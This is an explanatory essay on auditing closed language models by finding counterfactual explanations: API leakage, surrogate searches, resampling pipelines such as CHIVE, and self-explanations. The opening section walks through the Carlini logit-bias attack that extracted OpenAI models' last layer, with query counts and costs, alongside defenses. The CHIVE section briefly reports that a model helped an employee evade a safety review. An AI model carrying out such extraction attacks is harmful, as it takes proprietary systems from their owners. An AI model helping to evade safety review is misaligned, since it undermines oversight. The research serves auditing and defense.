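Companies have some reason to be careful with token log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the weights of a deployed language model through its API.

The last layer converts a list of activations into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities. The number of activations in the list, called the hidden size, is far smaller than the vocabulary. If the hidden size were two, every list of 100,000 logits would be a mixture of the same two lists, so a third prompt would normally add nothing new. Carlini and colleagues sent random prompts to an open model, Pythia 1.4B, and found that the logits stopped adding anything new after about 2,048 prompts, which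 is the model's hidden size. The collected logits also reveal the weights of the last layer, except for an unknown mixing of its dimensions.

OpenAI's API returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the full list of logits. But it also let users set a "logit bias", a number added to the logit of any token they chose. Adding 10 multiplies a token's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A token with a probability of 0.01% then rises to 69% and appears in the top five. Dividing its new odds by 22,000 gives back the original 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time and compared them with a fifth, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 queries for each prompt.

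Recovering the last layer cost $4 for a model called ada and $12 for one called babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden size, for $200 and $800. They did not extract the whole layer, which they estimated would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had approved the tests. It confirmed the hidden sizes and asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness at about the same time and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden size at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

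OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defenses including removing logit bias, adding noise to the outputs, and refusing requests that use logit bias and logprobs together. Withholding logprobs alone would not have been enough, because an attacker can use logit bias to raise a token's score until it just becomes the model's top choice, and the size of the increase reveals the token's logit. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack that used logprobs.

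Auditors can also use the leaked information. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the same outputs can reveal certain kinds of update to a model, which matters for counterfactual explanations because an edit that changed one version's output may not change the next version's. But the attack is weak evidence that token probabilities endanger a whole model. It recovers a single layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, because the model's calculations there are not linear.

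Gradients can reveal more. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Milli and colleagues showing that anyone who can compute the gradients of a certain kind of two-layer network can copy it almost exactly. Nobody had extended such methods to anything like a production language model, but the result gives companies a reason to guard gradients at least as closely as probabilities.

The 2024 attack may not be why the newest models return no logprobs. Some restrictions are older. In 2023, OpenAI stopped giving the probabilities of the tokens in the prompt along with those in the reply. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that reasoning models had lacked logprobs since the first one, o1-preview. OpenAI does say that dropping hidden reasoning when a user switches to a different family of models is a safeguard against distillation, in which someone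 trains another model on the outputs of the original.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

In the toy model, somebody who knew none of the weights could find the gradient by experiment. Submitting 2.01 instead of 2 gives a score of about 18.18. Dividing the increase of 0.18 by the 0.01 change in the input gives 18, which is the gradient. This technique is called finite differences, and researchers have used it to copy small neural networks that they could only query.

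In a language model with a hidden size of 4,096, the embeddings of a 200-token prompt contain about 820,000 numbers. Nudging each one separately would take about 820,000 queries, far fewer than the 20 million swaps. But the user would have to submit the nudged embeddings, and the APIs accept only text. Carlini and colleagues give this as one reason finite differences are intractable on production models. Images are a partial exception, since a user can make a pixel slightly brighter, but that does not help an auditor who wants to know which words mattered.

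Even an API that accepted embeddings would have to return precise scores. Suppose a nudge raises the probability of a crisis banner from 50% to 50.01%. If the auditor can only count how often the banner appears, they need about 50 million runs of each version for the difference to be as large as the typical sampling error. A larger nudge would be easier to detect but would give a poorer estimate of the slope at the original prompt.

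The smallest possible change to a text is to one token. Changing "loved" to "hated" and comparing the outputs measures the effect of that swap exactly, apart from sampling error, but gives no information about changing "loved" to "tolerated". Swapping tokens one by one therefore only repeats the exhaustive search.

An auditor can learn about many words at once by giving up some detail. McAleese and Keane describe LIME, which uses a simple linear formula to approximate a complicated model's behaviour near one input. For text, LIME generates many versions of the input with random words missing, records the outputs and fits a formula that gives each word a weight. Every version provides some information about every word, so the auditor does not need to run each one many times. The weights suggest which words to edit, but not what to replace them with. The formula also simply adds up the effects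 of deleting different words, and McAleese and Keane doubt that this can approximate a language model well.

### Ranking edits by token probabilities

If an API does return token probabilities, the auditor can measure small improvements without repeating each prompt. But the auditor still needs one call per edit, so testing all 20 million swaps would take 20 million calls instead of 600 million.

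To reduce the number of calls, most methods first work out which words matter. They delete or mask each token in turn and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. For a 200-token prompt, this takes 200 calls. Trying 50 replacements at each of the ten most important positions takes another 500. The search therefore needs about 700 calls, whereas a gradient search would use one backward pass and a few forward passes to choose its first swap.

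Pope and Fern compared several methods that don't use the gradient with CLOSS, their gradient-based method, on short film reviews. Each method could change at most 15% of the tokens. A version of BERT-Attack, which ranks words by leaving them out and takes its replacements from a language model, failed to change the label of 6% of the reviews for one classifier and 22% for another. CLOSS failed on 4% for both. The methods also differ in how they combine substitutions, so the gradient may not account for the whole gap. All the methods had access to the classifier's exact score, which an API user often lacks.

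Deleting words one at a time can miss a cause that appears more than once. If any one of the three normal blood results in the ChatGPT Health study was enough to suppress the crisis banner, deleting each separately would change nothing, and all three would rank at the bottom. Gradients can also miss such a cause, because they too describe the effect of small changes to a single prompt.

The lists of token probabilities that APIs return are also incomplete. If the answer the auditor is looking for is not listed, its probability could double or triple without the auditor noticing. Logit bias would bring the token onto the list, as it did for Carlini and colleagues, but for that reason a company may not let users combine it with logprobs. The lists also cover only the text the model has just written. When OpenAI still returned probabilities for the prompt, an auditor could add a harmful reply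 to the end of the prompt and see how likely the model was to produce it. Now the auditor has to wait for the model to write that reply.

Hidden reasoning would make logprobs less useful even if companies restored them. Suppose a model recommends emergency care in half of its runs. In one run, the model's reasoning leads to emergency care, and that answer has a probability of 99% by the time the model writes it. In another, the reasoning leads to a routine appointment, and emergency care has a probability of only 1%. Because the probability depends on reasoning that differs from run to run, the auditor has to average over many runs to estimate the 50%, much as with ordinary replies.

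### Searching on another model

An auditor who cannot compute gradients on the closed model can use an open model as a surrogate. The auditor runs a gradient search on the surrogate, collects the edits that change its output, and then tries those edits on the closed model.

The surrogate might be an open model from the same company. OpenAI, for example, has released the weights of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, developers can also see this model's raw reasoning, which the company does not offer for the models it hosts. The auditor could also train a surrogate to imitate the closed model's replies, but that is a form of distillation, which OpenAI is trying to prevent.

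A surrogate can be useful even if most of its edits fail on the closed model. Suppose the search proposes 100 edits and only one in 20 works on both the surrogate and the closed model. Running each edit 30 times on GPT-6 Astra takes 3,000 calls and costs about $50. The auditor can expect to find five valid counterfactuals. A few other edits may appear to work by chance, so the auditor should rerun any edit that seems to work before reporting it.

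Casper and colleagues list attacks that transfer from one model to another among the auditing techniques that need only black-box access. An auditor can therefore try the method, but the listing doesn't show how often it succeeds. Indirect evidence suggests the rate may be low. McAleese and Keane found that when general-purpose language models wrote edits for a separate classifier, the edits read naturally but often failed to change the classifier's label. Those models followed instructions rather than a gradient search, so gradient-based edits could transfer more or less often. In a particular audit, the tests on the closed model provide a better estimate than a general figure would.

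An edit is more likely to transfer if it works for a reason that both models share. Replacing "normal" with "abnormal" in a blood result changes what the message means, and any competent model might respond to that. A string of nonsense tokens may work only because of an accident in the surrogate's weights, or because the surrogate splits words into tokens differently. Auditors therefore have a practical reason to favour plausible edits, besides the fact that they are easier to understand.

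A search on the surrogate finds the surrogate's nearest counterfactual, but a smaller edit might change the closed model's output without changing the surrogate's. The surrogate also imitates only the language model. If a separate filter triggers the banner in ChatGPT Health, a search on gpt-oss can't reveal what the filter responds to.

Presenting the surrogate's gradients as an explanation of the closed model is much harder to justify. An auditor might compute which words in a prompt have the largest gradients on the surrogate, highlight them and report that these words drove the closed model's reply. The two models may well have given the same reply, but that only weakly supports the claim. Researchers who study model stealing distinguish between accuracy, where a copy performs as well as the original on some dataset, and fidelity, where it gives nearly the same output for every input.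 A surrogate that is only accurate may agree with the closed model on the original prompt but disagree on the edited versions, which are the ones that matter for a counterfactual.

A surrogate could match the closed model's output on every text and still have different gradients. Suppose that a vocabulary has only two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and that one model's score is e and another's is e², where e is the token's embedding. Both models give 0 for one token and 1 for the other, so they agree on every text that anyone could send. At 0, however, the gradient of e is 1, while the gradient of e² is 0. Swapping the first token for the second raises both scores by 1, which the first model's gradient predicts correctly, but the second model's gradient predicts no change. Gradients depend on how a model behaves between token embeddings, where there is no text to send, so no number of queries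 to the closed model can show that its gradients match the surrogate's.

Whoever chooses the surrogate can also shape the explanation. Casper and colleagues warn that adversaries can exploit black-box explanation methods to make harmful decisions look acceptable. A company that supplied its own surrogate could pick one whose gradients gave little weight to race or sex. Using several surrogates from different developers would make that harder, but even if they all highlighted the same words, that wouldn't show that the closed model relied on them.

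The auditor can turn part of such a report into a claim that outsiders can check. If the highlighted words include a normal blood result, the auditor can delete it, run both versions on the closed model and count how often the banner appears with each. If the deletion brings the banner back, the auditor has a counterfactual explanation of the closed model whose validity does not depend on how the surrogate works.

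## Finding counterfactuals by editing prompts and resampling

An auditor who can only send prompts and read replies can still search for a counterfactual by trial and error. Suppose a patient's message to a health chatbot brings up no crisis banner. The auditor deletes a sentence and resamples, which means sending the edited message many times, say 30, to estimate how often the banner appears. If it appears more often than before, the auditor keeps the deletion. Otherwise, the auditor restores the sentence and tries another edit.

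As a general procedure, the auditor has to:

1. choose a score for the behaviour and measure it on the original prompt;
2. propose an edit;
3. resample the target model on the edited prompt and measure the score again;
4. keep the edit if the score has moved the right way, and go back to step 2 until it crosses a threshold;
5. undo parts of the edit to find out which ones were needed.

Published methods differ mainly in where the edits come from and how many replies they spend on each one.

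### Choosing the next edit

The simplest source of edits is the prompt itself. Goethals and colleagues mask each word in turn and usually run each masked prompt ten times. If masking a word brings the score below the threshold, that word is an explanation. Their algorithm then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. Each explanation is therefore irreducible, meaning that masking only some of its words would not have been enough. The search ends after five explanations or 60 seconds.

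The choice of threshold matters as much as the search for edits. When Goethals and colleagues asked GPT-2 100 times for "a horrible short story about a dog", the average sentiment was negative. Removing "horrible" raised the average above their threshold of zero, but GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories. If they had required negative stories to be rare, the same edit would not have counted as a counterfactual.

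CELL, the method of Luss and colleagues, replaces words instead of hiding them. It splits the prompt into single words or short runs of words, masks some of them and has a small language model fill the gaps. The basic version tries every piece, keeps the best replacement and then repeats the process with the remaining pieces. For a prompt of n pieces, this can take n(n + 1)/2 calls to the target model, which is 210 calls for 20 words and 80,200 for 400.

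The main version works within a budget of calls set by the user. It starts from several edited prompts, some of them new edits of the original and others built on earlier edits, and tries a few further edits to each. It then drops the less promising half and spends more calls on the rest. On a summarisation task, the number of calls levelled off as the documents got longer. When CELL edited single words, it found a prompt that made Llama 3.1 8B contradict its original reply in 58% of cases, and the average edit was equivalent to 19% of the prompt's words. Editing pairs of words raised the success rate to 71% and the average edit to 26%.

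CELL runs each edited prompt only once, so some of these successes may be luck. If the model would contradict itself in 5% of runs regardless of the edit, a search that tries 50 edits has a 92% chance of finding at least one "success".

A search can also use partial progress to decide where to look next. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, do this for text classifiers. Their edits include deletions, antonyms, words typical of the desired label and suggestions from a language model trained on texts with that label. They discard any edit that makes the text much less natural, and rank the others by

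f = (1 − w)d + wh

Here d is the distance from the original text, and h is how far the desired label's probability falls short of the threshold, as a fraction of the threshold. The search expands the edit with the lowest f.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Edit A changes 10% of the words and raises the probability to 0.2, so its shortfall is 0.6 of the threshold. Edit B changes 30% of the words and raises the probability to 0.4, so its shortfall is 0.2. With w = 1, only the shortfall counts, and B ranks first. With w = 0.25, A scores 0.225 and B scores 0.275, so A ranks first because its score is lower. Gilo and Markovitch start with w = 1 to find a counterfactual quickly, then halve w in each round to favour smaller edits. In one result, "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" became "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining".

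In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) has a language model propose the edits, five at a time, and shows it which recent proposals worked. The search treats edits as branches of a tree. It favours branches that have done well on average but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The target is a separate classifier that makes decisions such as loan approvals from tabular data, so the results may not carry over to prompts.

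Tabei's search found an average of 75 distinct counterfactuals per case with 30 calls to the language model. DiCE, an established method that Tabei allowed 10,000 classifier predictions, found 21. But Tabei's counterfactuals changed about four variables each, while DiCE's changed about two, and Tabei's search took 232 seconds, while DiCE took one.

Gilo and Markovitch, like Tabei, limit calls to the models that propose edits and treat calls to the target as negligible. For an auditor of a closed model, calls to the target are usually the expensive part. Tabei's search needed about 127 classifier predictions per case. If each prediction required 30 chatbot replies, the search would need about 3,800 replies, compared with 300,000 for DiCE. A proposer that learns from its failures could therefore be more useful in an audit than in the setting Tabei tested.

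### The CHIVE pipeline

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process for language models, including the choice of which behaviour to explain. They built their pipeline, CHIVE, partly to test whether tools that read a model's activations help predict the effects of edits.

The pipeline first runs the target model on thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 replies to each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the replies for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. For each behaviour it selects, Opus writes a yes/no question for detecting it in a single reply, such as whether the reply misstates the range of a function. The wording of the question then stays the same, so the investigator cannot redefine the behaviour halfway through to suit the results. Another model,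 Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the question for every reply.

Next, an Opus agent investigates the cause by running 5–15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, collects another 30 replies and compares the rate of the behaviour with the original rate. In the more thorough version, the agent also tries to refute the obvious rival explanations. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations with an average of at least 8. The judge works independently of the investigator but is also Opus 4.6, so it may overlook the same problems.

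In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

randomNum(10, 2) picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma treated the parameter "max" as the upper limit and misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else in the script, Gemma made the error in only one of 30 replies. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The agent concluded that Gemma was relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

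Other investigations traced behaviours to a single phrase. One model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story remained a comedy when the phrase was replaced with "I love being accepted". Another model helped an employee evade a safety review when its system prompt included an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

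An investigation with the thorough settings cost about $1.90 in calls to Claude: 20 cents for screening, 96 cents for the experiments and 75 cents for the judge. A lighter version cost about 90 cents. These figures leave out the target models, which the researchers ran on their own servers. An auditor of a closed model would also have to pay for the target model's replies. Ten to 15 experiments need 300–450 replies, which would cost about $5–8 at the 1.7 cents per call estimated earlier for GPT-6 Astra. That is roughly three to four times the cost of the thorough version's calls to Claude, but still affordable for most auditors.

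### How small an effect 30 replies can detect

If a behaviour occurs at rate p₁ with the original prompt and p₂ with the edited one, and the auditor collects n replies to each, the standard error of the measured difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With 30 replies to each prompt and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 percentage points. By the usual statistical standard, the auditor would need a difference of about 25 points before ruling out chance. An edit that really raised the rate from 50% to 60% would produce such a difference only about 12% of the time. To detect that edit's effect 80% of the time, the auditor would need nearly 400 replies to each prompt.

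The error is smaller when the rates are close to 0% or 100%. In the randomNum example, the error is about 7 points, so the fall of 83 points is far too large to be due to chance. CHIVE is good at finding large effects like this one. When Karvonen and colleagues turned their experiments into a test set, they counted an edit as effective if it moved the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and they left out the edits in between.

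Rare behaviours are harder to detect by resampling. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its replies, a sample of 30 replies will contain no example 74% of the time, and an auditor could easily conclude that there was nothing to explain. Goethals and colleagues therefore used 100 replies instead of ten when they studied toxic text, but even 100 may not be enough.

### Edits that work by chance

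Searching for an edit makes false positives more likely. If each ineffective edit has a 5% chance of appearing to work, an auditor who tries 100 of them will get about five false positives.

In one of the toxicity results, an open model called OLMo wrote toxic text in six of 100 continuations of a 17-word prompt about the news site Breitbart. Goethals and colleagues counted a word as an explanation if masking it brought that number below five. If the true rate was 6%, masking a word that made no difference would still bring the number below five 28% of the time. About five of the 17 words would therefore count as explanations even if none of them mattered.

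The algorithm reported five explanations: "call", "Confederate", "Breitbart", "flag" and "high". Each reduced the count to zero or one, which would be unusual if the true rate was 6%. But the researchers had chosen the prompts that produced the most toxic text from a set of 1,000, and a prompt can rank that high partly by luck. If the true rate was 3%, about three of the 17 words would score zero or one by chance. Some of the five words may well matter, but these counts cannot show which.

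An error in the original prompt's measured rate can therefore distort the whole search. If the measured rate is too high by chance, every edit will seem to reduce it. CHIVE has a mild form of this problem, because it calculates the original rate from the same replies that led Opus to select the behaviour. The error hardly matters for a change of 50 percentage points, but it could easily produce a false change of 10.

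The remedy is to search with a few replies per edit, then collect new replies to both the original prompt and the edited prompt that the search selected. Karvonen and colleagues also give another agent a description of the edit, such as "remove this character from the story", and have it write its own version. About 90% of the effects they checked this way held up. The rest may have depended on the exact wording or been due to chance.

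To test their explanations on new prompts, Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that had most often explained why OLMo wrote right-leaning news stories, and picked 100 unused headlines containing many of them. OLMo's stories leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for randomly chosen headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", cut the rate to 31.4%. This is better evidence that the wording mattered, because the difference between the two sets of headlines might reflect their topics. The explanations were informative on average, but ten replies are too few to trust most explanations individually.

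### Edits that change several things at once

Even when an edit has a real effect, the auditor may name the wrong cause. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", OLMo wrote right-leaning stories in eight of ten runs. When the word "to" was masked, it did so in only one of ten. The drop is very unlikely to be chance, but it is hard to believe that the word "to" makes a story lean right.

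Masking a word adds a row of underscores to the headline as well as removing the word. The underscores may have made the headline resemble a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which led OLMo to write a different kind of text. That would also explain why masking "Trump", "Democrat", "accusation" or "challenges" had about the same effect. An auditor could check this by deleting "to" without adding underscores, or by adding underscores without deleting anything.

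Replacing one word with another is similarly ambiguous. If changing "worst" to "most important" makes a chatbot more forthcoming, the cause could be the loss of "worst" or the addition of "most important". Deleting "worst" and trying a few other replacements would help distinguish these two causes. The investigation of randomNum included such a control. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, so the agent could rule out that any new names would have fixed it.

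When an agent rewrites a conversation to remove one detail, it may accidentally change others, especially if the conversation is long. In CHIVE, a model that has not seen the results compares the original and edited prompts, describes the difference and flags edits that changed more than one thing. This check removed about 10% of the remaining test items. An auditor who wants to keep such an edit can test its parts separately. For an edit with two changes, this takes four versions of the prompt: the original, two with one change each, and one with both.

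### What one particular reply would have been

All these experiments measure how an edit changes the rate of a behaviour. Someone who received one bad reply may want to know whether the edit would have changed that reply. Running the edited prompt doesn't answer this, because the random choices made in sampling also change.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds, "It is the color of the sea." If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with new random choices, it might write "Thanks for asking" instead, which could be due to the new colour or to chance. Reusing the original random choices rules out chance, and the continuation might then be "It is the color of lavender."

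Chatzi and colleagues separate chance from the rest of the calculation so that they can hold it fixed. For each possible token, the system draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly its original probability.

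Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. The totals are −0.31 and −0.62, so the model writes A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers give −0.16 and −0.90, and the model still writes A. If the edit changes them to 0.3 and 0.7, the random numbers give −1.00 and −0.06, and the model switches to B. The method switches tokens only if the edit makes another token more likely relative to the original one. Chatzi and colleagues call this counterfactual stability.

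Their version requires control over how the model picks its tokens, and a record of the random-number generator's state at each step. Reusing the same seed is not enough, because an edit can change the number of tokens, so that later tokens get different random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a record by drawing random numbers that could have produced the finished text. But this requires the model's raw score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. The method gives a range of possible counterfactuals, because many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text.

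Ravfogel and colleagues applied this to changes inside the model rather than to the prompt. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome, a sentence saying that Bernard le Gendre founded it in Paris in 1308 changed to say that Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108. Because they held the random numbers fixed, they could tell that the edit had altered more than the location. The APIs of closed models provide neither the necessary control nor the full list of scores, so only the companies that own these models could run either method on them.

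Even a perfect record of the model's probabilities would not determine whether an edit would have changed a particular reply. Suppose a model says yes half the time to both the original prompt and the edited one, and chooses its reply by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. If it says yes to either prompt when the number is below 0.5, the edit would never have changed the reply. If it says yes to the original below 0.5 and to the edited prompt above 0.5, the edit would always have changed it. No outside test could distinguish these two cases. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, and justify choosing the Gumbel method by its simplicity and its history in research on how people make decisions.

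Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to that choice. The Gumbel method specifies how the model picks its tokens, but people normally regard this as a detail that could change without creating a different model. Taking the details of real systems literally would be no better, because if a program set its random numbers from the clock, the answer could depend on the day the user sent the prompt. Beckers also argues that counterfactual stability is the wrong preference for an explanation, because it favours replies close to the original, whereas someone seeking an explanation wants an edit that produces a different reply.

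Beckers proposes treating the model's choices as truly random. On this view, there is no hidden fact about what the model would have said to another prompt, and the original reply gives no information about what it might have said. The auditor can find out by running the edited prompt, several times if necessary, which requires only black-box access.

The two approaches can give different results. Suppose a one-token answer is wrong 60% of the time with the original prompt and 20% of the time with the edited one. Someone who received a wrong answer asks how likely the edit would have been to prevent it. Beckers's approach gives 80%, the share of correct answers with the edited prompt. The Gumbel method gives 67%. Under the Gumbel method, the edit never turns a correct answer into a wrong one in this example, so if 60 of 100 runs are wrong originally and 20 are wrong after the edit, the edit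 must have fixed 40 of the 60. Without any assumption about how the model picks its tokens, the probability could be anywhere from 67% to 100%.

The disagreement shrinks as the rates approach 0% and 100%. In the ChatGPT Health study, the crisis banner never appeared with the blood results and always appeared without them. If those are the true rates, every method implies that deleting the results would have brought up the banner for any particular patient. When the rates are less extreme, an auditor can report both and give the 67–100% range for the individual case. The range is more defensible than a single figure, which would rest on an assumption that nobody outside the company can check.

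### Edits that nobody proposes

The loop can test only the edits that a person or program supplies. Masking words will never reveal that adding a sentence would have changed the reply, and a model that fills gaps with likely words will seldom produce an unlikely one. The smallest edit an auditor reports is therefore only the smallest of those tried. Irreducibility is an even weaker property. An edit to three sentences may be irreducible, because it fails if any one of them is restored, even though changing a single word elsewhere would have worked just as well.

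A search that finds nothing is also ambiguous, because the right edit may be missing from the list or the behaviour may be a default that hardly depends on the prompt. Goethals and colleagues' example of such a default is a model that leans the same way politically whatever the user writes. Testing other prompts can help distinguish the two explanations. One of the models in the CHIVE study replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting code to MATLAB. It also plotted sine waves for other MATLAB prompts, but never for R or JavaScript, which suggested a default associated with MATLAB.

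Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model could nearly always produce an approximately correct explanation of a behaviour within 10–100 guesses. They tested this on four behaviours. Three of the researchers, with a larger team, had already found the causes by reading a model's activations. The group described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. One behaviour was replying in Russian to an English prompt, which came from training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not.

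Four cases is a small sample, and researchers had already identified the cause in each, so causes that are hard to guess are less likely to be included. CHIVE's test set has a similar bias, because Karvonen and colleagues removed behaviours that had only a vague explanation or that shifted with small changes in wording. Their results suggest that an auditor with a good language model will often think of the right edit when the cause is a clear feature of the prompt. They are much weaker evidence of how often the cause is something that neither the auditor nor the model would think to change.

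## Asking a language model to write the counterfactual

A trial-and-error search can test only the edits that somebody proposes, and language models can generate proposals easily. One model can write edits for another, but these are guesses because it has no access to the other model's internals. The auditor can also ask the target model what would have changed its own answer. So far there is little evidence that the target model has information about itself that outsiders lack, so there is little reason to trust its reply more than another model's guess.

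### When another model writes the edit

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes GPT-2 on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences to turn a sentence into a close variant. The user can add one of eight control codes, which name a type of change such as negation, deletion or a different quantity, and can put a blank where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids" and the code for negation, Polyjuice might write "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one".

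Crowd workers judged that a native speaker had probably written 76–86% of Polyjuice's edits, depending on the task. But Polyjuice generates these edits without using the target model. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, the target model is used only afterwards, to select the edits that change its prediction most.

A fluent edit can fail that filter because it doesn't change the relevant meaning. When people labelled Polyjuice's edits, they gave 40–63% of them the same label as the original. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the target's output. In Wu and colleagues' opening illustration, a sentiment classifier still labels "It is great for no one" as positive. Polyjuice has learned how people vary sentences, but this doesn't help predict where a particular classifier's labels will differ from human judgement.

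These failures can be informative. Wu and colleagues studied a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took 895 pairs the classifier had correctly labelled neutral and used Polyjuice to negate the second sentence. Adding "not" changed the label to "contradiction" about 43% of the time, while replacing a word such as "the" with "no" did so 93% of the time. An auditor who tried only one form of negation would have missed the difference.

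They also looked for edits whose effects contradicted SHAP, which, like LIME, scores the importance of each word. Thirteen graduate students studied the scores, tried their own edits and then predicted how a classifier would respond to the edits that contradicted SHAP. The students were wrong 45% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

General-purpose language models can write edits without special training. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, FIZLE. With its "naive" prompt, the model is given a text and the classifier's label and asked to make minimal changes that would produce a different label. With the "guided" version, the model is first asked to list the words that caused the label, and then to change as few of those words as possible. In FLARE, a related method described in *Truth or Twist?*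 (2025), the model is asked first for the underlying features and then for the words linked to them.

The model has to guess the list of words, because it sees only one text and one label. Guidance mainly makes the edits smaller. The table shows how GPT-4o did against DistilBERT, a small classifier. Edit size is given as a share of the text's length.

| Task | Prompt | Edits that changed the label | Average size of edit |
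|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Naive | 99.6% | 56% |
| Film reviews | Guided | 93.6% | 39% |
| News topics | Naive | 90.1% | 55% |
| News topics | Guided | 62.5% | 19% |

The naive prompt's near-perfect score on film reviews is less impressive because its average edit was equivalent to more than half of the review. GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o here, changing 97% of the labels with guided edits equivalent to only 14% of the review. But reviews have only two labels, and most people could guess which words to change. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, no OpenAI model changed more than 80% of the labels.

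FIZLE has a language model write an edit without testing it on the classifier. An auditor can do better by testing each edit and returning the failures to the language model, as Tabei's search does.

### When the model explains itself

To test a self-generated counterfactual, the auditor asks the target model a question and records the answer. The auditor then asks the model to edit the question, ideally as little as possible, so that its answer would change. Finally, the auditor sends the edited question in a new conversation and checks whether the answer changes.

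*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) ran this test on seven open models with 7–70 billion weights, using six datasets. In one problem about the final weight of a care package, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model raised the starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 when given it in a new conversation.

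On sentences from film reviews, six of the seven models produced the intended label with 84–99% of their edits, but on the maths problems, success rates ranged from 0% to 13%. The maths results probably understate how well the models could predict their own answers. An edit had to produce one exact number, and the researchers asked for the answer without the working, so a model could fail through poor arithmetic alone.

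The last step needs a new conversation. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues repeated it with the first answer and the request for an edit still in the context, the success rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% for Mistral Small 24B and from 6% to 85% for Gemma 2 27B. The edited problems were the same, but the context now included the target number. On film reviews, however, keeping the old context reduced the success rate of DeepSeek's reasoning model from 92% to 54%. An auditor who runs the whole test in one chat learns how the model continues that chat, which may differ from how it would answer the edited question in a new one.

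### Valid edits overshoot and minimal edits fall short

It is hard to tell whether a text edit is minimal, because nobody knows what the nearest counterfactual is. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs so simple that they could ask a model about every possible one. One of their three datasets describes houses by floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with 1,600 combinations in all. They asked each model whether each house would cost more than $1.5 million, and could then look up the nearest house that would have changed the model's answer.

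They measured distance by taking the change in each feature as a share of its range and averaging the shares. An edit's excess distance is

d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

where x is the original house, x′ is the model's edit and x* is the nearest house that changes the answer. Suppose the original has three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 3,000 square feet. Adding a bedroom moves it by 0.06. Turning it into the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, moves it by 0.64. If the extra bedroom would have been enough, the excess distance of the larger edit is 0.58.

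Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. When they simply asked for a counterfactual, the edits were nearly always valid. On the income dataset, 97% of them changed the model's answer, and every o3 edit did so on all three datasets. But o3's edits were larger than necessary, with an average excess distance of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. When the counterfactual required a more expensive house, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time.

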